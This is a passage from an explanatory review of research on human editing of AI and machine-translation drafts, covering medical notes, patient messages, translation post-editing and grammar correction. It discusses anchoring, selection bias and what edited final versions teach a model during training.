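Da Silva and colleagues attribute the pattern to a stigma against AI text, which makes experts unwilling to put effort into it. Perhaps the experts instead trusted the machine to organize an abstract but not to choose the right words. The keystrokes fit either explanation. Either way, a developer who collects corrections from highly educated editors may get many replaced words and few reorganized arguments. Imitation training would then copy the model's way of organizing a text, and comparison training would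 have few examples of better organization.

It isn't clear that this made the abstracts worse. Reviewers accepted 77% of the AI abstracts when editors knew the source and 71% when they didn't, but chance could explain the difference. Knowing the source also did little to help editors remove the AI's style. An AI detector still classified 77% of the edited AI abstracts as AI-written when editors knew the source and 82% when they didn't.

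### Ideas that never come up

An editor can reject the bad ideas in a draft and still miss what it leaves out, such as the baking powder in Do and colleagues' study. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes the same problem in people writing with an AI that suggests how to continue. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant favored one side, so they were choosing from a biased selection. They could agree with every sentence of the final text even if it omitted their best argument. The study wasn't designed to prove cause and effect, and a more neutral assistant might have less influence.

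*Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) is a rare study that counts missing ideas. Six analysts read 11 school improvement plans and listed the topics they found. Two worked without AI, two first saw a list of eight topics from an AI system, and two saw the same list with a warning that it might anchor them. Each pair then agreed on a joint list. The pair without AI produced 15 topics, the pair that saw the AI's list produced 8, and the pair that also saw the warning produced 11.

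A longer list isn't necessarily better, and with two people in each group, the difference could be due to who was in it. But all six analysts met and agreed on a final list of 13 topics, and five of those were missing from the AI's list, including attendance and the classroom environment, which schools would presumably care about. Some of the analysts in the discussion had never seen the AI's suggestions, and including such people may be the simplest protection against this kind of omission.

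### Opinions that move

A draft may also change what the editor believes. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about public controversies with an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had biased the suggestions towards one side, and in a survey afterwards, participants' own attitudes had moved towards that side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, and that few people realize they are being influenced.

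These participants were writing their own texts with suggestions rather than correcting a finished draft. A complete draft might influence people more, because it contains a whole argument, or less, because people approach it as something to check. The bias was also deliberate, and an ordinary drafting model may have milder leanings, though a slight bias in the same direction on every draft could still add up across thousands of editors.

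People who let a model do most of the writing may end up with more cautious texts. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a language model. Heavy use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the model. Twelve of them wouldn't let it write any of the essay, and people with no firm view on money may have been the most willing to let it write everything. The model therefore may not have caused the whole difference.

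### Warnings about anchoring

If people follow a draft because they don't realize it influences them, warning them might help. Akter and colleagues tested a warning in the second stage of their study, in which the analysts marked which of the 13 agreed topics appeared in each passage of 12 more plans.

| Condition | Agreement with the AI's labels | Agreement between analysts (Cohen's κ) | Speed (words per minute) |
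|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 55% | 0.57 | 74 |
| AI suggestions | 73% | 0.71 | 71 |
| AI suggestions with a warning | 71% | 0.69 | 90 |

Cohen's κ is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. When the analysts were warned about anchoring and told to be skeptical of the suggestions, their agreement with the AI hardly fell. They also worked faster, which you would not expect if they were checking more carefully. However, every analyst did the task without suggestions first and with the warning last, so practice may explain the speed.

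Some of the extra agreement may be good, since the AI could have pointed out topics that the analysts would have missed. Akter and colleagues had no independent right answer to compare against, so they couldn't separate good advice from undue influence. They also found no significant difference in how often people assigned each topic, but people can assign a topic equally often and still apply it to different passages. The higher agreement between analysts is itself a reason for developers to be cautious, because two editors who agree may both be following the same draft.

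Six analysts are too few to settle whether warnings work, but Williams-Ceci and colleagues got a similar result in a much larger study. Neither a warning about the AI's bias before the task nor an explanation of it afterwards reduced the shift in attitudes. A general warning may fail because it doesn't tell people which of their thoughts came from the AI. A doctor who knows about anchoring still doesn't know what they would have written without the draft. Writing down the main points of the reply before opening the draft might work better, because the doctor could then compare the draft with their own points.

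### Is unassisted writing the right yardstick?

Baumler's participants rated how well each text captured their style, and gave the AI drafts they had edited almost exactly the same scores as the texts they had written alone ($g$ = 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.19). Yet the edited texts were closer to AI writing, as measured by LUAR. Either the participants didn't notice what remained of the draft, or they noticed it (or would have if asked) and were happy with it.

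There is good evidence that participants overlooked some of the AI style in the drafts. They removed 23% of the em dashes, which many people know as a sign of AI writing. But they rarely changed words such as "exploring" and "guiding", which were common in the AI text and almost absent from what they wrote alone. Their ratings of their own style correlated at only 0.24 with LUAR's scores. If people recognize AI style by a few well-known signs, they may remove those and believe they have removed all of it.

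The case for trusting the participants is that the comparison was unfair to them. Baumler and colleagues measured each person's style from only two unassisted texts, written for different tasks from the ones they edited. LUAR also counts habits that nobody would want a model to learn. One participant added two lines with a typo and no spaces after the commas, which raised the measured similarity to the participant's own writing from 0.57 to 0.80. Correcting those errors lowered it to 0.70. Participants also found writing alone more effortful than editing, so they may have stopped before their unassisted texts were as good as they wanted. When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 of the 81 chose to edit AI drafts.

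Other results suggest that people notice more than the first explanation implies. In the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy users of the model complained that the essays were not in their own voice. Baumler's participants removed about twice as much of the AI style on tasks where they considered style most important, so they probably left some of it in other tasks because they put in less effort. They may have edited each text only until it no longer felt foreign.

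But approval after reading a draft is weak evidence that the draft had no influence. If suggestions can shift a person's view of the death penalty, they can probably shift a person's idea of what sounds like them, especially if people partly form such preferences as they edit. Readers' perceptions could provide another measure of influence. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) defines distortion by how readers perceive the writer instead of by changes in the text. A husband might notice at once that the vows don't sound like his wife, even if she is satisfied with them.

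Unassisted writing seems too strict a standard for style, because a person can sincerely like a phrase they would never have thought of. It is a better standard for content. If someone writing a recipe from scratch remembers the baking powder, that shows the editors who left it out could have done better, whatever they think of their versions.

A better experiment would randomly give each person one of two drafts, based on the same notes but written in clearly different styles. Half of the participants would see the phrases that remain from the draft highlighted as they edit. A few weeks later, everyone would see unlabeled pairs of phrases and choose one from each pair. In some pairs, one phrase would have survived from the participant's draft, and the other would be an alternative that a skilled writer had based on the participant's earlier letters, without the typos. Other pairs would contain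 corresponding phrases from the two drafts. Choosing takes one click, so participants would no longer keep a phrase just because replacing it was too much work.

If people replace the highlighted phrases and later prefer the alternatives, they had not noticed the draft's influence, and their unassisted writing was the better guide. If they keep the highlighted phrases and later like both versions equally, whichever draft they started from, they had accepted the wording, and a developer can stop worrying about it. But if people prefer the phrases from whichever draft they edited, the draft has shaped their preferences. A developer would then learn very little from asking editors whether they are satisfied.

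## Records of editing at work

Doctors and translators routinely correct machine drafts at work. Records of this work can cover tens of thousands of texts, and the people who edited them were answerable to real patients or clients. But nobody plants errors in ordinary drafts, so it is hard to know what the editors missed. There is also rarely a version written without the draft for comparison. The most useful studies of editing at work find a way to identify the missed errors or obtain such a version.

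### Medical notes before and after review

People can greatly improve a machine's draft. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), the source of the figures *For the record* reports, the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8%. The number of such errors fell even further, from 468 to 21.

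The 217 notes came from 144 doctors at two American health systems. A doctor dictated each note, software transcribed it, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor checked and signed it. To find the errors at each stage, the researchers had students transcribe the recordings word for word. The researchers counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's care, even indirectly, for example through a mistake in billing.

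| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 7.4 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| Signed by the doctor | 0.3 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

The transcriptionists removed most of the errors, but they worked in unusually good conditions. They could check the text against a recording, and the drafts were so bad that they were obviously unfinished. The doctors' task was more like checking a fluent AI draft, because the text they received had only about four errors per 1,000 words. The doctors roughly halved the number of clinically significant errors. The physicians in Biro's simulation did worse, missing two thirds of the faulty drafts.

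Some doctors can't have read their notes closely. Sixteen signed notes still had the marks that transcriptionists leave for words they can't make out, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Another doctor prescribed oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain, but the software left out "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. Together, transcriptionists and doctors removed about 96% of all errors and about the same share of the clinically significant ones, so they were no better at catching the errors that mattered most.

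The students' transcripts were not a perfect standard. The students had the transcriptionist's version in front of them, so they may have repeated some of its mistakes. Errors were also hard to find. In a sample of 33 notes, two annotators found 329 errors between them, but both noticed only 171 of these. Most of the errors that only one of them noticed were minor.

A recording also shows only what the doctor said, so if the doctor dictated the wrong dose, a perfect transcript has the wrong dose too. Doctors added information to 27% of the notes before signing, and a model given only the recording can't learn to supply it. Apart from those additions, the signed notes would be a good target for training speech recognition. But a doctor correcting an AI-written reply to a patient has no recording to compare it with.

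### The drafts that nobody edits

Doctors who are offered an AI-written reply can also ignore it, and they usually do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), by Mandal and colleagues, examined software logs from 75 health professionals in New York, whose patients sent more than 55,000 messages over ten months. Professionals who saw a draft could start with it or write their own reply, and they started with the draft 19.4% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (2025), by Hu, Guo and colleagues, lists similar rates from other hospitals of 12%, 17.5% and 20%.

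So a developer who collects edited drafts sees only about a fifth of the cases, and people don't choose that fifth at random. The New York professionals preferred drafts that were short, readable and informative. To see what this can do to the data, suppose that a system writes 1,000 drafts, of which 400 are good and 600 are poor:

| Drafts | Written | Used | Words an editor would change in each |
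|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 400 | 140 | 10 |
| Poor | 600 | 54 | 60 |

These invented figures also give a rate of use of 19.4%. In the developer's records, 72% of the drafts are good and the average edit is 24 words. If people had edited every draft, 40% would be good and the average edit would be 40 words. Relying on these records, the developer would overestimate the system and have only 54 corrections of poor drafts to learn from instead of 600.

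Heavily edited drafts are probably rare. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, the family doctor and researcher Tim Burdick guesses that a draft helps substantially only if the doctor has to change less than 30% of it. If doctors abandon drafts that need more editing than some limit like this, editing will look light in the remaining pairs of drafts and final versions, however bad the system is. The bias might sometimes run the other way, if people ignore good drafts because it is quicker to type "Yes, that's fine" themselves.

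The choice to use a draft also depends on who opens the message. In New York, physicians preferred short, neutral drafts, while support staff liked warmer ones. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, 16 primary care physicians judged replies written by AI and by health professionals. Their agreement on whether a reply was usable as a draft was 0.012, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The same draft could therefore easily end up in one doctor's record but not another's.

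Developers should keep the unused drafts too. If a doctor reads a draft and then writes a different reply, comparison training can treat the doctor's reply as the better of the two. This would recover some of the missing poor drafts. However, the doctor may have ignored the draft out of habit, without reading it. In New York, the system drafted replies to every message, but 80% of the messages never received a reply, so many drafts went unused because no reply was needed.

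A hospital could learn more by hiding the draft for a small, random share of messages and comparing the replies. Hu and colleagues describe a fairly similar study, in which some physicians got access to AI drafts earlier than others. Those with access spent longer reading, saved no time replying, and wrote significantly longer replies. They made substantive changes to the drafts but kept the pleasantries. This suggests that a draft's style carries over into the final version in ordinary work as well as in experiments.

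### Replies written without a draft

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger collection of 146,000 patient messages and the replies to them. According to the paper, clinicians wrote the replies themselves, although Dartmouth's announcement describes a study of a portal that uses AI to draft them. The hospital system did not allow the researchers to try their models on live messages, so the study estimates how much editing a draft would need rather than recording actual edits.

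The estimate compares an AI draft with a clinician's reply to the same message. A judging model takes the clinician's reply one sentence at a time and looks for matching content in the draft. If $R$ is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers, and $P$ is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, the score is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For example, a draft scores 0.27 if it covers 40% of the reply and the clinician could keep 20% of the draft. The researchers used about 144,000 of the conversations for training and tested the models on much smaller sets. On 100 partly synthetic messages, the best system scored 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

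They also had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages, and scored each clinician's reply as if it were a draft for another clinician to edit. The average was 0.24, slightly below the best AI system. Surely a doctor would not need to rewrite three quarters of a competent colleague's reply. The method assumes that the doctor has one reply in mind, is not anchored by the draft, and keeps editing until the draft matches that reply, even if the draft was already acceptable. The 26% therefore measures how much the texts have in common, and is a poor guide to how much a real doctor would change.

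The clinicians' replies are more useful for finding out what AI drafts leave out. Models with no special guidance asked about symptoms in only 2% of their drafts, compared with 36% of the clinicians' replies. They offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of the clinicians' replies. Some of the gap may come from the study's design, because a handful of paid clinicians, guided by a list of themes, wrote many of the replies. In one example, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A doctor editing that draft might improve the advice on diet and never think to ask about pregnancy.

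### What the draft leaves in a translation

Translation researchers have had both post-edited translations and translations written from scratch to compare for years. Most early studies counted mistakes and found that the post-edited translations were as good or better. In *Post-editese*, Toral (2019) looked for differences in style, using three collections of professional post-edits. One measure was vocabulary variety, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so it scores 0.8.

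In all six comparisons, vocabulary was most varied in the translations written from scratch, less varied in the post-edited ones, and least varied in the raw machine output. The differences were small, with the post-edited translations scoring 1 to 5% lower than those written from scratch and the machine output 3 to 11% lower. In the five comparisons where the editors had worked from the same machine translations, between 19% and 70% of the machine's shortfall remained after editing. The post-edited texts also followed the grammar of the original language more closely.

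Two of Toral's collections used "light" post-editing, in which editors make only the changes needed for an acceptable translation, so they had good reason to stay close to the draft. In one of these collections, the people translating from scratch worked from a Czech original instead of the text the machine had translated, and in the other they were volunteers. But the third collection had none of these problems, and its post-edited translations had the largest shortfall in vocabulary.

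The narrower vocabulary of post-edited translations needn't bother someone who reads only one. Toral describes a survey of Spanish-speaking immigrants in Canada in which 49% preferred a post-edited translation and 42% preferred one written from scratch. In a technical manual, repeating the same term is usually good. But thousands of post-edited texts give a developer a narrower sample of the language than people would have produced on their own. If editors then correct drafts from a model trained on these texts, the vocabulary could shrink further, although Toral didn't test this.

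The systems in that study predate today's language models. Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human-Only*, commissioned newer translations and had both people and a language model edit them. Expert raters marked the remaining errors, which a formula converted into a score. These are the results from English to German, where a lower score is better:

| First translation | Unedited | Edited by a person | Edited by a language model |
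|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translator | 3.79 | 3.53 | 2.76 |
| GPT-4 | 3.30 | 2.98 | 3.36 |
| Weaker translation system | 6.45 | 3.83 | 4.02 |

Translations that started from the same draft remained similar in wording after editing, as Toral would have expected. Before editing, GPT-4's translations were 3.15 points better than the weaker system's, and after people edited both, they were still 0.85 points better. So the quality of the edited text depended on the draft, at least when the drafts differed this much. A good draft can also help. The edited GPT-4 translations were significantly better than new ones that professionals wrote from scratch, though only about as good as an older set of human translations, which scored 2.80.

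Even so, raters found errors in most of the final versions. Editing raised the share of error-free passages in GPT-4's drafts from 33.5% to 45.7%. Major errors fell by only about 4%, compared with 41% for the weaker system's drafts. Another round of editing doesn't necessarily fix this. When a second group of linguists edited the professional translations again, the German score worsened from 3.53 to 3.70, and only the Chinese-to-English translations improved, by a small amount.

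The editors changed 68% of GPT-4's passages but only 35% of the professional translators', even though GPT-4's scored better and had fewer major errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that people overlook errors in human translations because the patterns are familiar. But in Hazra's experiment, people who didn't know the source changed AI-written abstracts less than human-written ones, so this may depend on the task or the model. The language model did best at correcting human translations, and people did best at correcting machine translations. A developer could therefore try having a model check the human's final version before training on it, although Liu and colleagues tested model corrections only on human translations written from scratch.

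### Corrections and matters of taste

Some edits change only the style. *Confident but Wrong* (Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) examines professional corrections of machine translations from English into Sinhala. The editors could improve the style but didn't have to. The researchers had GPT-5.2 classify 200 edited passages from literary texts, and it labeled 49.5% of the edits as purely stylistic. Three native speakers checked half of the sample and agreed fairly well with one another.

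A final version doesn't show which changes were corrections and which were matters of taste. A model trained to imitate final versions learns both kinds of change, and comparison training treats both as evidence that the draft was worse.

What people edit depends on the kind of text. The edits to Sinhala news were mostly to punctuation and spelling. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined AI-drafted notes from 200 medical visits and found that clinicians mostly changed clinical facts. The most common changes were to orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), followed by symptoms (30.3%), while changes to language style were much less common (7.2%).

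An edit to the content of an AI-drafted clinical note may not correct an error. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, some clinicians added details that mattered in their specialty, or stated a diagnosis with more or less certainty. Clinicians said they also edited to make notes sound professional and to shorten drafts that were "too wordy and paragraphy". A model can usefully learn such conventions if most clinicians share them. If one doctor wants the patient's own words and another wants medical terms, the model may learn neither preference.

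Wijesiri and colleagues trained a model to correct machine translations, but on literary texts its output was worse than the uncorrected translations. Retraining it without the passages whose edits were mainly stylistic didn't solve the problem. Yet the same kind of model learned useful corrections from edits to Wikipedia articles, even though almost as large a share of those edits (48%) were matters of taste. The researchers suspect, but haven't proved, that the literary editors handled similar problems in conflicting ways. They suggest having editors separate necessary corrections from optional improvements while they work, which would at least preserve a distinction that is hard to recover later.

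### When the final version becomes the reference

Developers also use final versions as references for scoring other systems. A common score in translation, BLEU, counts how many of a translation's words and short phrases also appear in the reference. Consider the second sentence of the doctor's reply to the patient with the sore knee:

> Keep taking your 10 mg of lisinopril, and come in for your blood test in May.

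The original draft had the same sentence, but with 20 mg and March. Another system might write, "Carry on with 10 mg of lisinopril, and have your blood test in May."

| Text | Words also in the reference | Two-word phrases also in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Original draft, with the wrong dose and month | 14 of 16 (88%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Other system, with both right | 10 of 14 (71%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |

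The draft with two wrong details scores higher because the doctor kept the rest of its wording. Any system that writes like the one that produced the draft would have the same advantage.

Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019), in *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, trained a model to rewrite machine translations in more natural German. On news texts originally written in English, rewriting lowered the BLEU score from 38.2 to 32.2, which would normally suggest a much worse system. But human raters found the rewritten translations slightly more fluent and accurate. The reference translations that BLEU compares against were also translated from English, and they shared some of the stiffness that the model had removed.

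The next year, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, tried to remove this bias by having linguists paraphrase the references. In a first trial with 100 sentences, the linguists changed very little. The researchers then told them to change as much as they could and to write their version without looking at the original. With the new references, BLEU's ranking of 22 translation systems agreed better with human judgments. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, rose from 0.72 to 0.79. The paraphrases worked better as references even though raters considered them slightly less accurate than the originals.

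Neither study used post-edited references, but such references very likely have the same problem, since Liu and colleagues found that translations stay close to their first draft. The problem would be particularly serious for a developer who trains a model on final versions and then scores it against other final versions that began as drafts by the same system. The score could rise because the new model has learned to correct the old system's faults, or because it has learned to sound more like the old system. Adding more references wouldn't help much if they all started from the same draft. To tell these two causes apart, the developer needs some references written by people who never saw a draft, or raters who judge the new model's output directly.

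## What happens when several people edit the same text

Ten competent people who correct the same sentence seldom produce the same text. In *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?* (2015), Bryant and Ng had ten native English speakers correct 50 essays by university students in Singapore. Bryant and Ng's poster gives all ten versions of one sentence, "Social media has been playing a vital important role in our lives today." Only two people corrected it in exactly the same way, and one left it alone. Eight of the ten objected to "vital important", but they fixed it in five different ways:

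| What the corrector wrote | Number of correctors |
|---|---|
| vital | 3 |
| vitally important | 2 |
| important | 1 |
| vital and important | 1 |
| vital, important | 1 |
| vital important (unchanged) | 2 |

A student wrote this sentence, but people who correct a machine's draft differ in the same way. Trusting one editor's final version means assuming that another competent editor would have reached an equivalent text. Whether that is true depends on why editors differ, and there are three main reasons:

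- **Alternatives.** Several versions are equally good, such as "vital" and "vitally important".
- **Taste or purpose.** One editor only fixes the grammar, while another wants the sentence to read well.
- **Mistakes.** An editor overlooks a fault or adds one.

### Telling the reasons apart

To measure agreement, Bryant and Ng treated one person's changes as the right answer and scored another person against them. If $P$ is the share of a person's changes that match, and $R$ is the share of the "right" changes that the person also made, the score is

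$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P+R}$$

which gives more weight to $P$. On average, people scored only 46 out of 100 against one other person. When nine people's versions all counted as right, and the scoring program used whichever was closest for each sentence, the average rose to 73. Much of the apparent disagreement was therefore between alternatives that somebody else had also chosen, although two people can also share a mistake.

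The scores depended heavily on the type of error. With nine versions to match, people scored almost 90 on noun number and subject-verb agreement, where there is usually only one fix. They scored far lower on word choice and word order.

A sentence may have far more valid corrections than ten people can produce. Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, asked crowd workers to correct 52 short sentences, changing only what was necessary. They estimated from how often each correction appeared that a sentence of 15 words or fewer has about 1,350 different corrections, most of them very rare. Other workers judged even the rarest ones valid 78% of the time. So an unusual correction is probably a valid alternative, though about one in five is likely a mistake.

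A developer who rewards a model only for matching a recorded version may teach it to leave faults alone. Suppose a model is 80% sure that a phrase is wrong and has a 60% chance of finding a valid correction, but the recorded version covers only 30% of valid corrections. Correcting the phrase earns the reward with a probability of $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$, while leaving it alone earns the reward with a probability of 0.2. If the developer had recorded enough versions to cover half the valid corrections, correcting the phrase would be more likely to earn the reward, with a probability of 0.3. Choshen and Abend estimate that this takes about 20 versions of a short sentence. They also found that the systems of the time made far fewer changes than people did.

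Differences of purpose are easiest to see when researchers assign the purposes. In *Evaluation of really good grammatical error correction* (Östling, Gillholm and colleagues, 2023), two native speakers corrected 192 sentences by learners of Swedish. One made the sentences fluent while staying as close as possible to the original, and the other was free to change as much as they liked. Both sets of corrections scored 3.9 out of 4 for grammar and 3.8 for fluency. A developer who had only one set would teach a model to edit either cautiously or boldly, and the scores give no reason to prefer one over the other.

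Without such instructions, people set their own standards. The most active of Bryant and Ng's ten correctors made 5,560 changes and the least active made 2,391. But the most active also made the fewest changes to spelling and punctuation, so the ten don't fall on a single scale from lenient to strict.

Some of this variation disappears when people discuss what they are doing. Östling and colleagues had two annotators rate ten sentences, talk about their ratings and then rate ten more. Their agreement on grammar rose from 0.45 to 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ten sentences are very few, and people can agree on a poor rule, but a discussion before the work starts takes little time.

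Human editors also make mistakes often enough to matter. *Analyzing the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Grammatical Error Correction* (2023) describes 38 cases in which raters scored the GPT models' corrections well above a human editor's, usually because the editor had left an error or awkward phrase unchanged. A developer who treated the human versions as correct would have marked the models down for fixing these faults.

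### Correcting or only marking

Correcting a text involves both finding faults and choosing new words. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) separated the two in a study at Heidelberg University. Ten native German speakers, eight of them students of translation or interpreting, worked on machine translations of English TED talks. Each person corrected 100 sentences, marked the wrong words in another 100 without fixing them, and chose between the two methods for a further 100. After each part, they also worked on the same 15 extra sentences, so the researchers could compare each person's work with the others' and with their own earlier work.

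The researchers reduced each person's work on a sentence to one number, the share of words that the person had changed or marked. They then calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement $D_o$ between scores for the same sentence with the disagreement $D_e$ that would arise if the scores were paired at random:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$\alpha$ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For numbers, the usual measure of disagreement is the squared difference. Suppose two editors change 10% and 20% of one sentence, and 40% and 30% of another. The squared difference is 100 for each sentence, so the observed disagreement, $D_o$, is 100. The average across all six possible pairs of these four numbers is 333, so $\alpha$ is $1-100/333$, or 0.70.

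| Method | Agreement between people | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Marking | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Free choice | 0.47 | 0.78 |

Surprisingly, people agreed less when they had less to do. Perhaps this is because a corrector has to keep working until the whole sentence is acceptable, while a marker has to decide how bad a word must be to deserve a mark, and that standard can shift within an hour. Markers also couldn't show that a word was missing or that the word order was wrong. How much a person agrees with their own earlier work roughly limits how much two people can be expected to agree.

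These figures measure how much each editor changed, not where. If one editor rewrites the first two words of a ten-word sentence and another rewrites the last two, they agree perfectly by this measure.

Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, and it also led to over-editing. Participants left 26% of the sentences unmarked, but only 0.3% unchanged when correcting, although the translations were about equally good in both parts. For example, one editor correctly changed the German word for a "thick" forest to the one for "dense", but also replaced an "it was" that needed no change with a stiffer phrase.

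Some errors in meaning still survived. The machine had changed the program name cadnano to "Caboano", and this stayed in the corrected sentence. Kreutzer and colleagues compare this to the game of telephone: a mistake that doesn't make the sentence less fluent goes unnoticed while the editor fixes more obvious problems. So one final version can contain both needless changes and a missed error.

### What a model learned from each

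Kreutzer and colleagues then trained the translation model on this feedback, using about 1,000 sentences of each kind. For corrections, they used ordinary imitation training. For markings, they trained on the machine's own draft $\hat y$ and gave each word $t$ a weight $\delta_t$:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{x,\hat y}\sum_t \delta_t \log p_\theta(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_{<t})$$

Unmarked words had a weight of 0.5, which makes them more probable, and marked words had a weight of −0.5, which makes them less probable. The evaluation compared the model's output with independent reference translations, using BLEU and TER, which estimates how many changes would turn the output into the reference.

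| Training data | BLEU (higher is better) | TER (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.9 | 58.6 |
| All corrections | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| One fifth of the corrections | 24.1 | 57.9 |
| Markings | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| Marks placed at random | 24.1 | 58.1 |
| Only the share of words corrected in each sentence | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| Only the share of words marked in each sentence | 24.5 | 57.6 |

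The markings helped as much as the corrections, even though people barely agreed on how much to mark. All the markings together took about as much work as a fifth of the corrections, and helped more than that fifth did. So if the editors' time is limited, a developer may do better to collect markings rather than corrections.

The gains were small, however, and part of them had little to do with human judgment, because random marks also improved the model slightly. The scores may also undervalue the corrections. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that over-editing taught the model wordings that differed more from the references but were no worse. Three bilingual raters compared 120 translations from each new model with the original model's. They judged 65% at least as good after training on corrections and 64% after training on markings, and the remaining third or so worse.

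The results do suggest that conflicting feedback needn't be useless, as long as people mark bad words more often than good ones.

### Professional editors and possible errors

A developer can also show editors where others have found problems. Sarti and colleagues did this in QE4PE, the study that planted errors in machine translations. They first had three professional translators per language correct the text independently. They then highlighted the passages that at least two had changed and gave the highlighted text to a new group of translators. Other groups saw highlights from a trained error detector or highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty, and one group saw no highlights. Each group had three translators per language.

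| Highlights | Text changed, Italian | Text changed, Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 14% |
| Passages that earlier translators changed | 12% | 10% |
| The model's uncertainty | 13% | 11% |
| Trained error detector | 16% | 9% |

Sarti and colleagues suggest that culture may help explain why highlights increased editing in Italian but reduced it in Dutch. Personal habits could also explain the difference, because only three people in each language worked without highlights. In that group, the Dutch translators changed nearly three times as much as the Italians.

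Translators did not consistently edit the passages that their colleagues had mostly agreed on. The Italian translators changed 37% of the text in these passages, and the Dutch changed 26%. These figures understate the agreement because they count characters, so correcting the ending of a long highlighted word counts as only a small change. Still, raters scored most of the edited texts as much better than the drafts, with no large differences between the groups, although a finer count of errors favored the Italian translators who saw the consensus highlights. People can apparently edit very different amounts and reach a similar overall quality, so many of their changes were probably optional.

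A follow-up study, *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), measured how closely translators agreed on which words to change. Across six translators' versions per language, the average F1 between two translators' choices was 0.41, compared with 0.27 for random choices. Some pairs of translators agreed much more than others, so a system that predicts errors can look better or worse depending on whose edits a developer tests it against.

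Knowledge of the subject makes a difference too. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared 16 experts in language technology with four translators and linguists. Both groups corrected French machine translations of research abstracts in the experts' field, and the researchers encouraged the experts to edit their own papers. The researchers then classified what happened in 24 drafts that both groups had edited:

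| Passage in the draft and outcome | Experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the editor corrected it | 255 | 194 |
| Wrong, and the editor's change was also wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Wrong, and the editor left it alone | 68 | 131 |
| Right, and the editor's change was harmless | 99 | 49 |
| Right, and the editor made it worse | 33 | 26 |

The experts corrected about 72% of the errors and the translators about 54%. On a scale where 100 is a perfect translation, the drafts scored 62, the translators' versions 78 and the experts' versions 87. But the experts also changed more text that was already right, and a quarter of those changes made it worse. The errors left in the experts' versions were more often omissions or overly literal wording, while the translators had more trouble with technical terms and complex noun phrases.

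Four translators are too few to represent a profession, and all the most serious errors came from one person's version of one text. The experts also knew what the author meant, which is unusual. But the table shows why a raw count of differences is a poor guide, because a developer who compared only the final versions could not tell harmless changes, missed errors and new errors apart.

### Seven kinds of fault in AI prose

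Fiction might seem the worst place to look for agreement, because taste matters so much. Yet Chakrabarty and colleagues found that professional writers object to many of the same things in AI prose. Before the main study, eight writers edited 200 AI-written paragraphs and labeled each problem in their own words. They came up with about 50 labels, which two of the researchers merged into seven kinds of fault:

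- clichés
- unnecessary explanation
- overwrought "purple" prose
- poor sentence structure
- too little detail
- awkward wording
- inconsistent tenses

The researchers kept a category only if at least four of the eight writers had pointed out that kind of problem, which is good evidence that the complaints are not one person's quirks. But the researchers, not the writers, decided that "fluff" and "show don't tell" were the same complaint, so the list looks tidier than the writers' own judgments.

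Agreement was weaker when three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. They averaged 9.4, 6.0 and 6.3 edits per paragraph. When one writer marked a passage, its overlap with another writer's marks averaged 0.57, where 1 is complete overlap. The average fell to 0.23 when marks counted as overlapping only if both writers had chosen the same category.

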